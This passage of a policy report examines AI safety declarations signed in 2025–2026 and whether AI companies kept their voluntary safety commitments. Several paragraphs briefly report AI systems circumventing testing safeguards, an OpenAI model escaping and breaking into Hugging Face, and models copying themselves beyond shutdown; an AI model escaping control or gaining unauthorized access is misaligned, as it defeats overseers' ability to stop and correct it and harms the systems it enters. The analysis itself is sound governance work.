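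Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American endorsement more hopefully, as a possible sign that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while refusing binding rules. For advocates, the endorsement has one advantage over the Biden administration's signatures at Bletchley and Seoul, because President Trump's officials cannot blame it on their predecessors. But all the wording worth quoting is in the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

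Other American statements that week may prove more useful, and not only to safety advocates. In a separate declaration with India, the United States promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". A company facing a strict rule could quote that promise against the government proposing it. Brookings also notes that Kratsios called both regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and spoke of working with Congress on a national policy. An American senator asking what became of that policy could cite the administration's own plan, which is a better starting point than a declaration the administration can satisfy by doing nothing.

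Britain declined to sign the Paris summit statement partly because it lacked practical clarity on global governance. A year later, it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which offers less on the subject. That left Britain more open to criticism, since Members of Parliament could ask ministers which practical questions the New Delhi text had settled.

### Critics and institutions

CeSIA, the French centre that helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, titled its newsletter on New Delhi *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). It complained that the declaration relied on initiatives without legal force, and counted 15 uses of "voluntary", though the official text has ten. It partly blamed the American position but argued that other countries could go ahead without the United States. It also noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind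 and Anthropic had all called for some kind of global oversight within a few days of one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those remarks weaken the idea that the companies' leaders openly demanded an empty text, although calling for oversight, like signing the declaration, involves little commitment.

The AI Now Institute objects to the earlier summits as well as New Delhi. A month before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh and colleagues wrote that the safety vision had been diluted from one meeting to the next, and that endorsing voluntary regimes can create "the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. But they also faulted the earlier texts for concentrating on future risks from the most advanced systems and neglecting jobs, competition and children's safety online. The binding, verified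 red lines that CeSIA wants would not address much of AI Now's complaint if they covered only those systems. Advocates who want both groups to support one draft would therefore have to reconcile different priorities, as the governments did on a larger scale.

The summits' defenders can answer the charge of illusion by pointing to concrete results. The British government told Parliament that the results of Bletchley included the world's first AI Safety Institute and a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio. Bengio presented a new edition of the report in New Delhi. According to Brookings, it discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which ministers had taken up in Seoul and then dropped. The American safety institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was still convening an international network of such institutes in March 2026.

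The Paris and New Delhi summits produced less that was relevant to catastrophic risk. The Paris signers welcomed an observatory on AI and energy at the International Energy Agency. They also reaffirmed plans for a UN scientific panel on AI, and the UN General Assembly had confirmed its 40 members by the New Delhi summit. Governments had already agreed to create that panel in a UN compact the year before Paris, so only a small part of the credit belongs to that summit.

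The broad declarations were also only partly responsible for the safety institutes. Britain founded its own institute. The plan for a network came from the eleven parties to the Seoul leaders' annex, and the same eleven had joined leading AI companies in a separate statement at Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). So a small group with a definite task was working within the large summit from the start. The large summit still helped by bringing leaders together and giving the scientific report an international audience.

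An institute with its own staff can keep testing models after a host drops the subject from a declaration, and the scientists kept reporting after the Paris summit sidelined them. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and CeSIA reports that the Swiss want to return to questions of governance. Advocates could ask them to put the Seoul ministers' unfinished proposals on thresholds back on the agenda. Twenty-seven governments have already signed a statement saying they planned to work on those proposals.

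## The smaller groups that signed stronger AI texts in autumn 2026

In February 2026, 90 countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that did not mention risk. That autumn, two much smaller groups signed texts that warned of it. The leaders of Finland and Norway published the Call for Control with other signers on 21 September, and President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together governments and AI companies in support of the Paris Call on 9 November. Most of the duties in both texts are still loosely defined.

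### What the leaders called for in September

At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later, the signatories were 21 countries and the Commission, and by 24 September campaigners were citing more than 27 heads of state and government.

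In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders wrote that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

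"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the text, but the leaders addressed it to companies. A company can require its own staff to carry out testing, but it can also drop the rule when a deadline approaches. Only a legislature or regulator can make testing legally mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to propose a law. A prime minister could sign the text and leave testing to company policy without contradicting it. The request to explore an institution is just as easy to satisfy, since a single meeting would be enough.

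The Call for Control scores 2 out of 5 on the five-question yardstick. It names a specific act (testing before deployment) and the companies that should perform it, but it has no deadline, no way to check on the signers and no consequence for failure. Even a 2 overstates its strength, because no company signed it. Under the definitions used here it is an endorsement, although a much more specific one than the New Delhi declaration.

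The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India all stayed out, as Stanciuc noted the next day. In a speech to the General Assembly that same day, President Trump dismissed efforts to put AI under international control as a "globalist scheme", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the newspaper's paraphrase, he added that his government would encourage the technology and not rein it in, while watching it closely and seeking to keep the American lead "safely and responsibly". An American critic could try to hold Trump to the promise of safety, but the rest of the speech offered little to use against him, because he had told voters and diplomats the same thing.

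Many more leaders spoke about AI than signed anything. In that week's speeches, 135 leaders raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A campaigner seeking more signers can therefore quote over a hundred speeches.

### What the Paris Call commits its signers to

About 50 people took part in the Paris meeting, many by video, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The Élysée published the result as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the September text, it was signed by the companies that would have to change their conduct.

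The drafters carefully distinguished what signers "commit" or "agree" to from what they merely "recognize" or "acknowledge". The table uses the version on the Dutch government's website.

| Subject | Who | Verb | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating frontier models | All signers | "committed to establishing" | No date; builds on existing frameworks |
| Publishing evaluation findings in a standard format | All signers | "agree" | Non-sensitive findings only; no date |
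| Complying with safety standards | All signers | "commit" | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Disclosing capabilities and known risks | Developers | "commit" | No date or level of detail |
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Developers | "commit" to support it | "Where appropriate"; "consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | "commit" | Only operations within their control; nothing on when to use them |
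| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers | "acknowledge" the risk | No act required |
| Continuous risk management and internal testing | Developers | "recognize the importance" | No act required |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" for clear law | No act required |
| Sharing information on serious incidents | All signers | "committed" in the heading, "recognize the value" in the detail | Strengthen existing arrangements; explore whether a new mechanism would help |
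| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit" | Concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds; no date |

The developers' promise on outside evaluation has the most qualifiers, and as written it requires almost no change in what they do. They will support such evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets an outside body test its models for a week before release can carry on as before, and one that rarely does so can say that its existing arrangements don't provide for more.

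Critics could still use the clause. If "existing" means existing on 9 November 2026, the clause sets a minimum, and a developer that later cut its evaluators' access would fall below it. But nobody outside the companies has a complete account of the access arrangements on that day, so a company can describe whatever it does next year as its existing practice. Advocates could create a record by asking each signing company now which evaluators it admits, to which models and for how long, and publishing the answers.

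The shutdown promise sounds more demanding because it extends to training and to models that a company uses only internally, where outsiders see least and where none of the summit declarations had set a duty. But a developer can usually already stop a model that runs on servers it owns or rents. Signers promised only to have a mechanism, not to use it after any particular event. The text's examples include "restrictions" as well as shutdowns, so a company could comply with something much weaker than an off switch. The words "within their control" also exclude copies that other people have downloaded, which matters for signers such as Mistral AI that let anyone download some of their models. They also exclude a model that has copied itself to somebody else's computers, when a shutdown would be most urgent.

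The signers also promised "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. Companies already have to obey binding standards, so the promise adds something only where an authority has recognised a voluntary standard. For the American developers, the most relevant authority is in Washington, and the United States did not sign.

Governments made one fairly specific promise of their own, to offer channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. A journalist could ask each government how to reach its channel. The promise changes less in Finland, France and the Netherlands, because a 2019 EU directive already required them to provide protected channels for reporting breaches of much EU law. Employees worried about a danger that no law yet covers would gain most.

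The signers agreed to publish evaluation findings and build a shared public repository. This is the other promise that outsiders can easily check, since they can see whether the repository exists. But the signers will decide for themselves which findings are too sensitive to publish, and they set no deadline for adding findings to the repository.

The Paris Call also scores 2 on the yardstick, because it names specific acts and separates what developers must do from what governments must do. A generous scorer could add a third point for including independent evaluation as a way to check compliance. The Seoul ministers' statement of 2024 has the same score, but it sets a target date without specifying who must meet it. Adding Seoul's date to the Paris Call would take one line and make the call noticeably harder to evade.

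The official versions differ by one word. The Élysée and the Dutch government list "verification" among the areas in which the signers want immediate results, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits it. The difference matters very little, because none of the clauses that follow sets up a way to verify whether signers keep their promises.

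### Who signed in Paris

The Dutch government's list of signatories differs from early reports. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) named six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia). The Prime Minister of Canada published the same names and added that the list was open to new endorsements and was "being updated". The Dutch list has nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and omitting Sakana AI.

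Late signatures explain the three extra countries. The Dutch government does not explain the missing company, which may have withdrawn or been left off the list by mistake. Two weeks later Macron put the totals at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). If he was counting people, as the Finnish president's office did in September, the number of countries could be slightly lower than 18.

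The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The group has far fewer countries than New Delhi's, but it represents a much larger share of frontier development than the Call for Control, since it includes OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies with the strongest public models. The third is Google, whose AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Because Britain endorsed independent evaluation by signing, critics can press its government to require such evaluation of Google DeepMind.

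On 4 December, Google appeared with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, which says the ten principles for "responsible development" followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted them. Google's absence from the Paris Call therefore doesn't show that it generally refuses to make promises. It may have objected to a clause, or to signing a text that governments had also signed, but its reasons are not public.

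France, Britain and Japan had all stayed out of the Call for Control seven weeks earlier. Only five of the twenty countries that launched the Call were among the nine that signed in Paris. Germany is one of the fifteen that did not sign, although the German company Black Forest Labs did. Some of these governments may not have been invited to the meeting, which had fifty people.

### Whether the words got harder as they travelled

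Each of these texts refers to earlier ones. The Paris summit statement of February 2025 only noted the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul. The Paris Call credited those commitments, along with the Call for Control, the Security Council's AI meeting of 23 September and other initiatives, with having "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation".

A citation of this kind does not commit signers to the demands, and the Paris Call weakened or dropped three of them. In September the leaders wanted testing to be mandatory and to take place before deployment. The Paris Call applies neither condition to outside evaluation. The leaders also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, but the Paris signers only recognised the value of strengthening their existing arrangements. The Paris Call omits the international institution the leaders proposed. The nearest substitute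 is a sentence recognising the role of NAAIMES, an existing network of government testing bodies.

The wording weakened between a text that companies had not signed and one that they had. The companies plausibly bargained for the softer wording, though no drafts are available to confirm it. The Paris signers strengthened other parts by adding shutdown mechanisms, whistleblower channels and published findings. They also named "loss of control" as a risk, which governments had not done in a summit declaration since Seoul. A company's own qualified promise may also be worth more than a stronger demand that it never accepted, since critics can quote the promise back at it.

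Dropping the demand for an institution did not persuade the United States to sign the Paris text. Trump had attacked schemes to control AI globally, but the text contained none, and his treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting. The drafters may have dropped the demand to win US support, or for other reasons, such as the companies' preferences or a wish to avoid duplicating talks at the UN.

Barbados and the UN held the next meeting, a special summit on AI safety, in Bridgetown on 23 November. Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed development*. Ranne's government had helped to launch the Call, so it had an interest in saying so. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*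 (2026) provides some independent evidence for her claim. It quotes Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados as saying that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Mottley's wording fairly describes the Finnish and Norwegian text but adds no duty to it.

Much of the summit was about expanding AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in that capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. These measures would not restrain a frontier company, but they are serious requests from countries that cannot test a model themselves, and the poorest signers have more use for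 them than for a rule on developers they don't host.

At the summit, Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He had asked for such a framework at the General Assembly in September. In Bridgetown he added a one-year deadline, which is an improvement on paper, but he leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to remind governments of it.

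The strongest proposals at Bridgetown came up in speeches. Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles before they get access to markets, allAfrica reports. Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its AI agents broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to be able to shut off a company's models in an emergency, as a condition of buying them.

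Loss of market access worked as a penalty for oil tankers, but it would achieve little if attached to the present text, because Google or Meta could sign, keep their current arrangements with evaluators and go on selling. The penalty would become useful if governments tightened the principles once market access depended on them. Companies can foresee that too, and would fight over wording they now accept without much trouble. France would also need its EU partners to agree, because the EU sets most of the rules for its single market.

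The autumn's texts mostly repeat earlier demands. No later group added a date, a number or a penalty to an earlier demand, except that Guterres set a deadline for a framework whose contents nobody has agreed on. The only strengthening was in who signed and in a few new promises by developers.

### What advocates asked for next

Three days after leaders launched the Call for Control, the campaign groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect published their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They welcomed the Call, invited more governments to join it and asked all of them to open negotiations at once on international thresholds and an authority able to verify them. CeSIA and The Future Society had helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and AI Safety Connect is a non-profit that brings governments and safety researchers together.

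They mainly demanded a limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, until developers can do it safely. They pointed out that companies already warn about crossing this threshold, but set, measure and judge their own limits. They wanted governments to start from those limits and turn them into one common threshold that outsiders verify. This is clever because a developer would find it awkward to call its own published limit unreasonable. But a company that expects a regulator to adopt its limit has a reason to publish a loose one.

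The groups also wanted an independent authority with power to enforce the rules, including for models that companies use only internally. They wanted auditors to choose the scope of their tests and publish their findings without the company's permission. The Paris Call falls furthest short of their requests on auditing, since it leaves evaluators working within "existing practices and arrangements". It includes the shutdown mechanisms they requested but puts developers in control of them, whereas the groups had wanted governments to be able to organise an international response.

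The Future of Life Institute signed that statement and published a tougher list of demands on the same day. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, demanded licences before both development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and the exclusion from national markets of companies that fail basic safety requirements. He addressed these demands to "every country". A state without a frontier developer cannot license training, but it can close its market, so the last demand is the one most governments could act on without waiting for the United States or China.

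Four days later its policy director, Mark Brakel, responded to the leaders in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026). He called their proposed institution and the offer by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to accept on-site inspectors "excellent first steps". He warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return, and urged them to invest in ways of verifying an agreement through computer hardware, which could make a later deal between the United States and China possible. The Paris Call does not settle whether companies will get such a shield. Governments there recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". A law could provide that certainty either by making developers pay for the damage or by capping what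 they owe.

The groups took different positions on the Paris Call. The Canadian list of civil society supporters includes AI Safety Connect and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation. CeSIA complained that the text lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc, who also noted the absence of shared risk limits. The table of verbs shows that CeSIA's criticism is accurate, but AI Safety Connect was not necessarily wrong to support the text. Supporters have a better claim to take part when the signers design the evaluation framework, while outside critics can say more freely that the framework lacks substance. Advocates probably benefit from having both, as long as the supporters are willing to complain if nothing has happened by next autumn.

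### Incidents or earlier promises

A supporter of the broad strategy could see this history as a success. Governments warned about loss of control in 2023 and 2024, stopped mentioning it, and raised it again in 2026, this time together with companies. The earlier warnings may have kept the idea respectable until governments needed it.

The Call for Control points to a different cause: AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". It does not mention Bletchley or Seoul. OpenAI's escaped model had broken into Hugging Face in this way in the summer. Aguirre recounts that on the day the leaders published their text, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Two days later Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council together with Altman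 and Amodei. OpenAI and Hugging Face then both signed the Paris Call.

Finland and Norway, the two governments that launched the Call for Control, were not committed to it by their own earlier warnings either, since neither had signed the Bletchley declaration or the Seoul ministers' statement in its own name. Nine of the 20 countries at the launch had signed in Seoul. Those nine were a third of the 27 Seoul signers, while only about 7% of the other UN members were at the launch, so past signers were more likely to sign again. Selection could explain the whole difference, because governments that worry about frontier AI will tend to sign every text on the subject.

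Incidents alone do not explain the signings. The American government had the same news, about a company under its own jurisdiction, yet its president rejected international control. A frightening event probably moves governments already inclined to act, and gives the others no reason to stop arguing about sovereignty. The Paris signers could also build on the earlier summits. NAAIMES grew out of the network of safety institutes that leaders had planned in Seoul, and the companies' commitments there gave the drafters a precedent for asking developers to sign.

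The timing suggests that incidents were the main cause. For two years after Seoul, governments had a detailed description of models evading human oversight, with 28 signatures, yet their declarations became milder. They restored the warning within about ten weeks of OpenAI confirming such an escape. Advocates who want a stricter clause in the next text would benefit from drafting it before the next incident, with a date and a named tester, because governments may be willing to consider it for only a few weeks.

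## Whether AI companies kept the promises they signed

Few of the texts that governments have signed contain a duty that critics could show they had broken. AI companies have made more specific promises, and some are now old enough to check. In 2023 and 2024, governments collected the same fairly mild promises from many companies at once, as in the broad strategy. Meanwhile, Anthropic, acting alone, bound itself to a much more demanding rule.

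### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to share information about risks, and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Finally, they promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on each major model, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) said the companies were making these commitments "immediately",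 so there was no deadline, and the administration put nobody in charge of checking whether the companies kept them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%.

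The companies did best on promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models can do, which is also good marketing. They averaged 92% on labelling, but half make no audio or image models and passed by default. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average was about 17%. (Wang and colleagues also print 22.9%, but that figure is inconsistent with their company scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government non-public access for testing, and only they had tested for every danger on the White House's list.

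A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, but for most commitments the companies had not promised to publish any. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Other scores are probably too generous. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

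The scores are weak evidence of whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the text better, which is the selection effect again. Some of the promises also barely applied to some later signers, since a company that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights to protect. The White House could have given these companies different duties.

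### What the Seoul signers published

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories included the largest American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Z.ai of China, then called Zhipu. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed.

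The full text, reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, required each company to publish a safety framework, a policy for handling severe risks from its models, before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. According to a footnote, it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

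These commitments score 3 out of 5 on the yardstick, higher than any of the governments' declarations, because they name an act, a responsible party and a deadline. Their weakness is that each company writes its own thresholds. The forum post described the commitments as close to the best available, but warned that a company could publish a meaningless framework and people might not notice.

In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signers. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing. Those six included all three Chinese signers, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also noted, and Mistral, which still had no framework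 in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Mistral signed the Paris Call five months later.

The frameworks are weaker than the publication rate suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best passage from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

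A score of 18% doesn't mean that a company broke 82% of its Seoul promises, because the criteria demand much more than the Seoul text does. Most of the researchers' employer, SaferAI, is also not a neutral party in one case, since it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The detailed results are more useful than the totals:

| Promise at Seoul | What the 12 frameworks contained |
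|---|---|
| Thresholds that someone could assess | Eight scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds; many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" |
| Keeping risks below the thresholds | None showed that its safeguards against misuse would be enough |
| Not developing or deploying if safeguards fail | Four scored 50% on a policy for halting development; the other eight scored 25% or less |
| Considering outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Only OpenAI and G42 described outside checks on safeguards against misuse, and both kept them optional |

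OpenAI showed that a numerical threshold is possible. Its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applies when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. The companies could say they had kept their promise on outside testing, because the words "as appropriate" left the decision to them. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

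A capability threshold offers little protection when the company that wrote it can remove it, as Elon Musk's company xAI did in 2025. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. xAI had also promised to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report a model's tests and limitations.

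The newest scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and the experts weighted the indicators as they saw fit, so a difference of one grade means little. More significantly, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

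The Seoul text allowed such changes if a company published its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation. Without one, an outsider can't tell whether a company has learned something about the risk or merely wants to release its next model.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made even easier promises. The signers of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reported that they promised to improve understanding of how people use AI, in order to inform policy on jobs and other issues, and to evaluate models in more languages and cultural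 settings. Both promises could be valuable to India, but a company could keep them and still release a dangerous model.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as its most capable model yet, without a model card. Two weeks later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) compared this with Google's White House promise to publish a report on every major release that advanced the state of the art. Google said that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. It published a model card in mid-April and a longer technical report in June.

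PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful models, took up the case. Its members emailed their MPs, and on 29 August it published an open letter signed by 60 parliamentarians from several parties. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). According to TIME, they included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, and they wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent".

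The campaigners relied on the transparency promises in the Seoul text. Google had agreed to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and to explain how any outsiders, such as governments, took part in assessing its models. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, among them Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

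Google could defend that answer because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting. A report three weeks after launch complies, even though millions of people may have used the model by then. The label "experimental" was also useful because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text specifies whether an experimental version counts as a release. The campaigners evidently saw the problem. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), they asked Google to clarify its deployment commitments and publish a specific timeline for its safety evaluations. Campaigners against Britain's cluster munitions had likewise turned a vague phrase into a claim they could test.

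The complaint had only a modest effect. Google had published the missing documents before the parliamentarians wrote, probably in part because of the earlier press coverage, and it never accepted that it had broken a promise. It published a model card with Gemini 3 Pro that November, but the EU's AI Act required documentation for new models by then, so the card can't be credited to the letter alone. Even with the support of 60 parliamentarians, the critics had no way to penalize Google for the delay. Their case would have been much harder to answer if the Seoul text had included the phrase "no later than the day of release".

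### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any government asked for one. The policy sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. The May 2025 version described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

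*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a person who helped devise such policies in 2023, explains their purpose. If a company may not train its next model until certain safeguards exist, commercial interest should push it to build them quickly. Some evidence suggests that this worked. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the model and its use to develop weapons, because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough for its policy to require them.

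On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version's contents page begins with "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety", and Anthropic now recommended to the whole industry much of what it had once promised to do by itself. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also took on new duties to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside review.

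In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked, fix the policy's shortcomings and make its decisions more transparent. The main argument for dropping the unilateral pause was that if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies carried on, the world would get the dangerous models anyway, and Anthropic would have less influence over how they were built. The change was less abrupt than the headlines suggested, because the 2025 version already had a clause under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent protections. That version also left the security requirements for the next safety level undefined.

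Critics replied that a promise is worth very little if it lasts only until it becomes hard to keep. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that walking back even a soft promise hurts a company, even when it has a strong reason. The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel complained of shifting standards. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. They valued the new reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They also worried that rivals would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

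GovAI is right that a false promise would have been worse, because governments might have relied on it. But Anthropic's honesty in 2026 doesn't restore the value of its 2023 promise. An advocate who had counted on the company to stop by itself would have lost that protection without any vote or negotiation, as the models became more dangerous.

The narrow strategy also achieved something here, because one company's policy became the model for the frameworks that 20 companies promised at Seoul. Lawmakers in California and New York then required frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them, as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes. The willingness to stop alone did not spread with the format. The Future of Life Institute reports that by summer 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and that Google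 DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. Each offer depended on the other leading companies, including those in China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. These offers will matter only if someone organises the agreement, which no single company can do by rewriting its own policy.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is also voluntary, but it sets out a way to comply with the AI Act, which binds every company offering such models in the EU. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed by 1 August, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures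 that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

Meta still has to obey the Act and must find another way to prove that it does. The European Commission offers signers less paperwork and more legal certainty. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) added that signers could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that stayed out of the Seoul commitments lost only some good publicity, whereas one that stays out of the EU code has to do extra work to show that it complies with the Act.

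The next table sets each company's signatures beside the grade that the Future of Life Institute's experts gave its safety framework in July 2026.

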